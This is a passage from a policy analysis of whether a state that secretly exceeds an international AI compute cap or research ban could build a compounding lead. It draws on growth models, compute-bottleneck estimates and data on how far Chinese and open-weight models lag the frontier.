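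The practical effect of such a gap is hard to estimate. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might correspond to a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson applies roughly this comparison to a six-month lead in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*. He thinks such a lead would amount to about six orders of magnitude. The assumptions behind the middle row of the table give nearly five orders of magnitude for six months, or seven if software has no ceiling. A gap of 9 or 60 times is one or two orders of magnitude, a serious but not obviously overwhelming advantage.

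A faster research loop also gives a lasting compute advantage less time to add months to the lead. At an eightfold speed-up and r = 1.2, software doubles 24 times in about six months if nothing limits it. A rival with two-thirds of the chips takes about eight months. The cheat gets there only about two months earlier, but software improves a great deal in two months at that speed.

The time it takes to turn an improvement into a better research model limits how quickly the loop can accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay to the growth equation. Its main quantity is a reproduction number for improvements, by analogy with an epidemic. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. When the exponents are constant, it equals r.

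In Burtsev's model, research speed can rise at most r-fold per cycle, however many chips a project has. Research speed triples in the second year of the r = 1.4 example, but with his half-year cycle it could at most double. The cheating project would therefore pull ahead more slowly, though its rival would face the same delays and still be four months behind. The limit is weaker if AI can shorten the cycle, as Davidson and Houlden expect.

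### When only the cheat automates research

If the treaty forbids automated research and the rivals obey, they no longer follow the cheating project along the same path, because they aren't running the research loop.

Suppose the treaty holds algorithmic progress to 30 percent a year, but one project with the same chips as its rivals secretly starts the loop from the r = 1.4 example. After one year its software is 12.9 times as good as at the start, and theirs is 1.3 times as good. After two years the figures are 3,125 and 1.7. At the permitted pace, the rivals would need 31 years to reach the level the cheating project reached in two. Because that project has no extra compute, its advantage comes entirely from breaking the research ban.

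If, as before, full automation makes research eight times faster on a full-sized stock of chips, the hidden project needs more than a certain share of that stock to start out faster than its rivals.

| Exponent on compute | Rivals use human researchers without restriction | Treaty holds rivals to 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.2% |

With an exponent of 0.3, the threshold is 0.1 percent in the first column and practically zero in the second. A hidden project with 1 percent of the chips is therefore too small to matter in the first column, unless the exponent is very low. It could win in the second column. At an exponent of 0.7, its software improves about 2.4-fold in the first year, while everyone else's improves 1.3-fold.

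Restrictions on research therefore slow progress for everyone who obeys them but also lower the amount of compute that a violator has to hide. The calculation assumes that the hidden project already has an AI that can do research without people. If the treaty came into force before anyone had built such a system, the project would first have to build one itself with very few chips.

A defector might benefit from research that others have done but aren't allowed to use. Under *Plan A*, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to implement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a defector could gain a large advantage almost immediately by implementing all the banned algorithms. It adds that a single project running a secret intelligence explosion could have superintelligence within a week.

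A week is much faster than anything in the calculations above. If superintelligence takes a thousandfold improvement in software, reaching it in a week would require research about 130 times as fast as today's, or 16 times as fast as Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for the start of the loop. The warning is about the 2030s, by which time *Plan A* would have let companies accumulate far more chips and many unused algorithms. It has little bearing on a small overrun soon after a treaty takes effect.

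Once the rivals discover the breach, they can stop obeying the ban and start the same loop, provided they have equal chips and can automate their own research. The lead then stops growing and stays at the length of time they took to notice and respond. A project that cheats unnoticed for six months stays six months ahead for the rest of the run, and by the earlier estimate its software is then tens of thousands of times better. Under a research ban, how long a project stays hidden matters much more than whether it has 1.1 or 1.5 times the permitted chips.

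### Other models of unequal rivals

Most formal models of AI races cover the competitors' choices, such as whether to skimp on safety, but include little about how a lead grows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) surveys several of these models. The closest to a treaty is Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm race, in which each firm watches the other's progress and can stop for good. They focus on how quickly the firms can monitor each other and how rational each believes the other to be.

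*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) does model the gap itself. Its leader and follower are economic blocs, and it tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. Without the links to deployment, the technology gap (in logarithms) changes at a rate of c times its current size, so it widens if c is positive. For small gaps between two projects with equal compute, the growth equation gives the same rule, with c equal to (λ − β) times the current growth rate. In the r = 1.4 example c starts at 0.4, and in the r = 0.78 example it starts at −0.4. Sytsma considers values of c from −0.30 to 0.50.

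Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them, and this share barely depended on the length of the head start. A longer head start made the divergence more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46 to 62 percent as the head start lengthened. This fits the result for two projects, where r determines whether a gap widens and the original lead sets its initial size. The percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on the very wide input ranges he chose.

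The top of his range for c also looks too high. He assumes that only the leader automates research, and that an eighth of the resulting speed-up becomes a lasting advantage. This gives the leader an extra growth rate of about 0.5 a year. His equation then multiplies this rate by the size of the gap, so a leader that is already far ahead pulls away much faster than his reasoning supports.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive c. Nearly all the others reached it because the leader kept reinvesting its income in more hardware. A compute cap that held would close that route. It would also close the one in Forethought's argument about economies, since a capped state can't turn a larger economy into more chips for AI research.

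Burtsev also models several developers at once. He agrees that more compute usually speeds up progress without changing whether small gains grow or fade, though it can do both if it strengthens the feedback. He also finds that developers who share improvements can have an explosion together when none of them could have one alone. In his illustrative scenarios, an open group of developers reaches superintelligence about four years sooner than a closed group, despite putting in 20 percent less research effort. A developer that cheats on the treaty and works alone could therefore be below the threshold for an explosion while rivals who share their work are above it.

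The feedback from AI-automated research may still be too weak for a small lead to compound. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports by Anthropic's staff imply about 9 percent, and those reports probably overstate the gain. At 9 percent, a one-off lead in capability would shrink. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and they warn that developers with small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power. They make this warning in their discussion and don't derive it from their equations, which leave out competition between developers.

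An appendix to the same paper raises a different possibility, that better algorithms are of little use without more training compute. In its extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. On a fixed stock of chips, algorithms stop helping once their efficiency reaches the level of training compute, and capability stays at the square of training compute. A cheat with 1.5 times its rival's training compute would end up 2.25 times as capable and stay there. Neither project would have an explosion, but the rival would never catch up without more chips.

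## The compute that experiments need

The growth equation counts a project's chips only as a way to run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, because nobody can reliably predict which changes to a training method will work. If useful algorithms can be found only through large experiments, a project with a fixed stock of chips will soon have more ideas than it can test, and the loop will stall.

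### Dividing up the chips

A project that automates its research has three main uses for its chips: training the next model, running copies of the current model as researchers, and running the experiments those researchers design. Each hour of chip time can go to only one of them.

Final training runs take a small share of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs of models it released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account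 for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

There is almost no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI researchers. As one clue, Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Only projections give a complete split. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company in 2027 will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent to generate training data, with most of the rest going to training runs and customers.

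A company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to how much 1 percent more of it would speed up research. That split, with about five times as much spent on experiments as on AI researchers, therefore makes sense only if 1 percent more experiments would speed up research about five times as much as 1 percent more researchers. Greenblatt's formula instead gives the two nearly equal weight.

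A cheating state faces the same trade-offs. Suppose its main training run takes 10 percent of its research compute. If it makes that run 50 percent bigger without adding chips, it has to cut everything else by about 6 percent. It can also run fewer full-size experiments, because each test at the scale of its best model now takes 50 percent more compute.

The trade-off is severe for a hidden project. Suppose a legal project has 100 units of compute a year and spends 10 on its main training run, while a hidden project has 1 unit a year. With the same methods, the hidden project would need all its compute for ten years to train that model, leaving none for AI researchers or experiments.

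### Substitutes and complements

A shortage of experiments matters less if extra thinking can make up for it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without extra wheels. If σ is very high, the inputs are nearly interchangeable. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per worker by σ percent.

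The usual production function for research effort is

(γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula that Greenblatt uses. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements. In that case ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, no matter how many researchers there are or how good they are.

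The table gives equal weight to labour and compute and measures speed relative to today. The third column uses the 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden imagine. The last column is for a project with the same labour whose researchers become another 20 percent more productive, roughly the gain METR's pilot suggested for a 50 percent overrun.

| Elasticity σ | Highest possible speed | Speed with 900 times the labour | Gain from researchers 20% more productive |
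|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 30 times | 10% |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 10 times | 4% |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 5 times | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | almost none |

The compounding argument relies on the gain in the last column. A slightly better model makes the cheat's researchers slightly better, which is supposed to help it improve its algorithms faster. If experiments and labour are complements, this gain fades as AI labour becomes plentiful. Extra chips have the same direct value in every row, since a state with 50 percent more researchers and 50 percent more experiments does research 50 percent faster.

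*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* works out when a loop on fixed chips can explode. If σ is above 1, r (the returns to software research) has to exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour has to exceed 1, which is much harder to satisfy. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, a constant team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI.

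### Estimates from four companies' budgets

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending. They had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for each company's published models, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to staff.

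Their first specification uses labour and raw compute as inputs. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. Their second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current model, so it replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

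The same budgets support opposite conclusions depending on whether the price considered is that of a unit of compute or a frontier-sized experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on it, as they would if compute could replace staff. But models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on something whose price was rising, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

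Neither estimate is very reliable. The first fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. The second stayed around zero or below in all their checks on the data, but it has a more serious problem. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company could run and puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which may by itself push the estimate towards zero.

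Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for exploration in 2024 as for its final runs. If the ratio was nine in every year, the estimate of σ is unaffected, but nobody knows whether it was stable.

Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Randomising compute budgets would be a better test but expensive, so they suggest also asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. A treaty inspectorate could ask the same questions.

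### What past discoveries cost

Another way to study the bottleneck is to estimate how much compute researchers used to make the discoveries that matter today. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and estimates how powerful the hardware was.

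Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is a 25,000th of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for one training run. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations. They were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

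Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a hardware limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which helps explain why MIRI, where he works, also wants to restrict research.

The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that used significant compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If those trends hold until 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. The growth may partly reflect how much compute researchers had. Researchers with less might run smaller experiments, stop failing ones sooner, or look for different kinds of ideas.

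The count also leaves out much of the compute that research uses. It includes only the paper that introduced each idea, not the failed attempts before it or the larger tests that led companies to adopt it. It excludes post-training and any discoveries that companies kept secret. It also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A discovery can take little compute to make and still have only a small effect without a large training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern improvements from a small language model one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying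 the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold in small runs to 29-fold in larger ones. If that trend continues up to the compute that developers used in 2023, an early transformer is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale. Dividing compute better between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, multiplies efficiency by another 3.7. All the other changes they could account for together multiply it by only 2.6. Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total gain.

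Part of what forecasters measure as yearly algorithmic progress may come from building bigger models with the same algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, for small runs of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, or 35 percent a year. A cap that fixes the scale of training would remove the part of progress that comes from building bigger models. Developers could still find new methods, but methods that help only above the cap would be of little use to anyone who obeyed it, and researchers might never notice them.

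A cheat with a larger training run could get slightly more than its rivals from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer's advantage grows by about 63 percent for each 4.1-fold increase in compute. At that rate, using 1.5 times the compute makes the transformer another 15 percent more efficient. If all algorithms behaved this way, a 50 percent compute overrun would have the effect of one of about 73 percent. With compute frozen and algorithms improving tenfold a year, the cheat's head start would grow from 2.1 months to 2.8. A project with a hundredth of its rivals' training compute would also use that compute only a fifth as efficiently.

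The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and everything since 2023, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. They show that scale mattered greatly for one historic change of design, but it could matter more or less for the next important change.

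### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

Researchers might ease the bottleneck by experimenting on small models and predicting what will happen in large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests how small the models can be. Earlier researchers had found that scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a model's loss to its size and data, were unreliable in small models, which Lourie and colleagues blame on poor tuning. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings for each model size, they saw no regular curve. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 they fit an accurate curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million.

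The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip. If training data grow in proportion to model size, a model with 268 million parameters takes about 4,500 times as much compute to train as one with 4 million. Trying all 256 combinations at the smallest size therefore takes about 6 percent as much compute as a single run at the largest. AI researchers could also set up and read hundreds of these small runs without losing focus.

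Lourie and colleagues tested their method on where to place the transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The field had spent years on this question, and the team's small experiments pointed to the arrangement that developers eventually chose. But the team warns that extrapolating the loss itself compounds small errors, so they recommend using small models to learn how a design behaves, not to make precise forecasts. Their method also covers only changes to the model, and much of recent progress may have come from better data.

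Their largest model is also tiny by current standards. Beam, the open model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501 billion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as theirs. Before the final run, Reflection AI tested changes to pretraining on successively larger models, so small tests narrowed the choices but it still needed larger ones. It then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips and saw no sign of a plateau. Nobody has shown that experiments on one chip can predict the results of training like that.

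In Whitfill and Wu's model, using smaller experiments doesn't change whether an explosion is possible if their size stays a fixed fraction of the main run's. Researchers who can always learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the main run can run a thousand times as many, but they still run short of experiments once labour has grown enough. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller experiments, going from a thousandth of the main run's size to a ten-thousandth and beyond.

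Better researchers can also get more from each experiment, by choosing more promising ideas, designing cleaner tests and stopping failures early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Economic estimates of σ miss this effect because they come from industries that hired more workers rather than much cleverer ones. Those industries also changed their ratio of labour to capital by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude.

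The author, Davidson, also doubts the low estimates of σ because of the speed limits they imply. If σ were about 0.7, as estimated for American manufacturing, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress only sixfold. He finds any limit below tenfold implausible, and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. On that view, the bottleneck would hardly matter early in an explosion but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

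His other main reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Alan Chan and colleagues point out in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that this doesn't help if experiments have to match the capability of the best model. Better algorithms also make training that model more efficient, so the project aims for a more capable one, and an experiment at that level needs as much compute as before.

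Davidson answers that companies' training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that supply could run has fallen for ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which only the number of frontier-sized experiments matters. But the absolute size of experiments grew enormously over the same period, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, that growth produced much of the measured progress. So we can't tell from this record what would happen if experiments stopped growing, as they would under a cap.

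A fixed cap on each run would at least stop frontier experiments from needing more compute over time. The best legal model would always take the same amount of compute, so a given stock of chips could always run the same number of full-size experiments.

### What the bottleneck does to a cheat

When a state overruns the cap, the need for compute to run experiments limits the feedback from better models much more than it limits the original compute advantage. Suppose labour and experiments are complements and both states have plenty of AI researchers. A state with 50 percent more total research compute can run 50 percent more experiments, so it moves about 50 percent faster for as long as the breach lasts. This is the most favourable case for extra chips in the two-project model, where a 50 percent margin added 15 months to the lead over a 30-month run. But experiment compute now limits the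 speed of both states, so a slightly better model barely raises the cheating state's pace.

A state that exceeds the cap only once, to train one larger model, gains less because it can run no more experiments than its rivals afterwards. The size of its advantage depends on how much experiments limit the pace of research. Suppose software now doubles every three months, as Davidson and Houlden assume. At their eightfold speed-up, a five-week lead at full automation would make the state's software about 9 times as good as its rival's. The gap would be about 5 times if experiments limited research to six times today's pace, and 1.7 times if they limited it to twice today's pace.

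A hidden project is limited far more, because its ceiling falls in proportion to its stock of chips. If a full-sized project could reach at most 6 times today's pace, a hidden one with 1 percent of the chips could reach at most 0.06 times, however clever its researchers were. If the full-sized project's ceiling were 32 times, the hidden project's would be 0.32 times. In both cases the hidden project would fall behind rivals who relied on human researchers alone.

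A hidden project could still beat rivals who obeyed a strict research ban. If we again assume that software today improves at a pace of one doubling every three months, a project at 0.32 times that pace would improve its software about 2.4-fold in a year, compared with the 30 percent a year assumed under a restrictive treaty. At 0.06 times that pace, it would improve by only 18 percent and fall behind those rivals. These are upper limits, because the project would also need some of its chips to run its AI researchers and train its models.

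The form of the cap also matters, because under a low limit on single runs, even full-size experiments need little compute. About 10,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in three days, so a hidden project of that size could run some 120 experiments a year at the largest legal scale if it did nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A legal company with that many chips could run at least 24,000 such experiments a year. The hidden project would lose an open research race by a wide margin, but 120 full-size experiments a year may be plenty if the treaty has stopped everyone else from looking for new algorithms.

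## How capped rivals keep up

The two-project calculations assumed that neither side learns from the other. Real developers copy each other constantly, which is the best argument against compounding. Chinese AI companies have perhaps a ninth of the compute of American companies, yet their models are only months behind. If a state exceeded a cap by 50 percent, rivals at the cap would have two-thirds of its compute, so they should be able to stay even closer.

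### What a follower can copy

Published methods are the easiest thing to copy, because a follower doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts that led to them. Some developers also publish their trained models. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them and examine their design. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a proprietary one released 64 days earlier. A state with chips but no AI industry of its own could therefore start about two months behind the public frontier.

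Distillation lets a follower learn from a model whose weights are private by training on its outputs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes Chinese laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for this purpose. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who calls this a shortcut that saves the laboratories from investing in their own data. If Ho is right that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, a follower can gain a good part of that progress by training on the outputs.

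Employees who change jobs take unpublished methods with them, but they don't always move from the leader to the follower. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that higher pay and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to the United States.

Spies can take ideas or a model's weights. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival could take most of it overnight by theft or distillation, and he notes that the leading companies are not on course to secure themselves against attacks by a state. In the two-project model, with an exponent of 0.7, a lasting 50 percent advantage in compute adds four months to the lead each year. A rival that stole the leader's best model and methods once a year would never fall more than about four months behind. Stealing only the weights would help less, because they don't include the training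 data or methods.

A follower can also gain just from knowing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning so that competitors couldn't train on it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January, 130 days later by Raschka's count. DeepSeek may have had other help, though, since OpenAI says it trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

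None of this gives the follower more chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still give it an advantage in deploying AI. Rivals under an equal cap would have a much smaller compute disadvantage.

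### Borrowing the leader's researcher

Once models do the research, a follower could obtain the model that does the leader's research as well as the results. The economist Parker Whitfill gives an example in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, taking the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The growth equation partly supports him. If the follower can run GPT-8 on the same scale as OpenAI does, the two have equal research labour. The follower's algorithms are less advanced, so its next improvements are easier to find and it improves faster than OpenAI. In the r = 1.4 example, a small gap between two projects with equal chips at first widens at a rate of 40 percent a year. If the follower can use the leader's model, the gap instead shrinks at a rate of 100 percent a year, which halves it in about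 eight months. Under the equation, the follower catches up with OpenAI but doesn't overtake it, because OpenAI can also use GPT-8 to train GPT-9.

Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown how OpenAI could legally or technically stop GPT-8 from helping competitors. People who replied suggested that OpenAI wouldn't have to, because it could keep its best models for itself and sell weaker general models, very capable but narrow ones, or products its AI had made. If automated research takes a lot of compute, OpenAI could also limit how much each customer can run. Not all of Whitfill's critics thought this would work, because someone might well steal the weights.

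Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In September an American developer reported that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China. So in this one skill, the restricted model was only five months ahead of an open-weight one. But Anthropic had released another strong model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, and followers could have learned from that.

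For a company, keeping the best model internal means giving up sales. A state that wants a military or research advantage may not care.

### How far behind China is

The United States and China offer a natural experiment because the United States has far more compute and China copies what it can. Wang puts the American compute advantage at about seven times, and Parrack puts it at nine.

Estimates of the lag in models vary more. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models with proprietary ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka and Epoch AI use broad indexes of capability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security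 Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both test cyber skills. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, two of which DeepSeek couldn't have seen.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |
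| Mozilla | Open-weight models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Leading American and Chinese companies | 6 to 9 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because people measure it differently. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the lag comes out too short if it is dated from the leader's model just above the follower, and too long if it is dated from the one just below. Raschka uses the model just above. By his method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was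 71 days behind in July 2024, which was the time since GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, scored Llama 3.1 well below GPT-4o, which no open model matched until DeepSeek V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. The post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a test they can see. I expect distillation to have a similar effect, making followers look closer to the leader than they are, because it copies how the leader's model answers familiar questions.

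The length of the lag does not prove that copying matters. At G = 12, the conversion formula turns a seven- to ninefold advantage in compute into a lead of 9 to 11 months, which is longer than almost every lag in the table. Copying could explain the difference, but so could a higher G or a smaller compute advantage. At G = 50, the same advantage gives a lead of only six to seven months. Parrack puts a leading American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 times, which gives six months at G = 12 and less than four at G = 50.

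The history of the lag is better evidence. Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year on both sides, the leader's algorithms improve tenfold a year, and the follower copies nothing. On a log scale, the leader advances by ln 5 + ln 10 = 3.9 a year, and the follower by ln 5 + (ln 10) / 1.9 = 2.8. The follower needs about 1.4 years to match a year of the leader's progress, so its lag should grow by four or five months every year.

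The gap has not widened in this way. SemiAnalysis's estimate of a seven-month lag in 2024 matches Epoch AI's average for the whole period since 2023. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Either ideas, data or chips are reaching the followers, or their researchers get nearly twice as much out of the same compute.

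Chips explain only part of the lag. Amazon faces no export controls, but its open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, almost three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

### Rented chips and the distillation crackdown

Chinese companies have used many more American chips than export controls were meant to allow. Until November 2026 they could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how an American agency began mapping these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

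Smugglers supply more chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is more than five times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Horinger has about 7 percent as much compute as the largest American site, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

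Rhodium Group estimates that ending the rentals, the smuggling and the licensed sales of one Nvidia chip would double America's compute advantage in 2027, from 6 to 12 times. If so, these routes provide about half of the compute available to Chinese companies. By the conversion formula, losing half their compute would set them back two months at G = 50 and just over three at G = 12, and would also slow their research from then on.

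The contribution of distillation is harder to measure, but events in late 2026 provided a rough test. American companies tightened their defences against distillation in late summer, and for about two months no Chinese company released a notable flagship model. Some commentators concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation all along. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. The commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats the launch as a counterexample to that conclusion, and reports Moonshot's claim that the earlier K3's gains came from original architectural changes. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind at its release and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

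One model is weak evidence, and Moonshot could have trained it on outputs that it or others had collected before the crackdown. The next year should be more informative, because a rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November closed the rental loophole, and Chinese companies now face tighter limits on both chips and distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they could fall up to nine months behind.

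### When the leader works in secret

American companies sell access to their models, publish some of their research and lose staff to competitors. A state that exceeded a cap only in its declared data centres might keep doing this, and its rivals could keep learning from it. A secret project wouldn't sell access, so rivals couldn't distil its model or use it for their own research. It would publish nothing, and outsiders might not know what it had shown to be possible. Rivals could learn from it only through espionage and the occasional defector.

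Meanwhile the project could read everything its rivals published. Suppose two states have equal chips, and each would make one unit of algorithmic progress a year on its own. If only one publishes, it still makes one unit, while the secretive state makes between one and two, depending on how much their discoveries overlap. The secretive state could therefore progress up to twice as fast without any illegal chips. If it had 1.5 times as many chips as the open state, and progress scaled with chips to the power of 0.7, it would make 1.33 units a year on its own and up to 2.33 in total.

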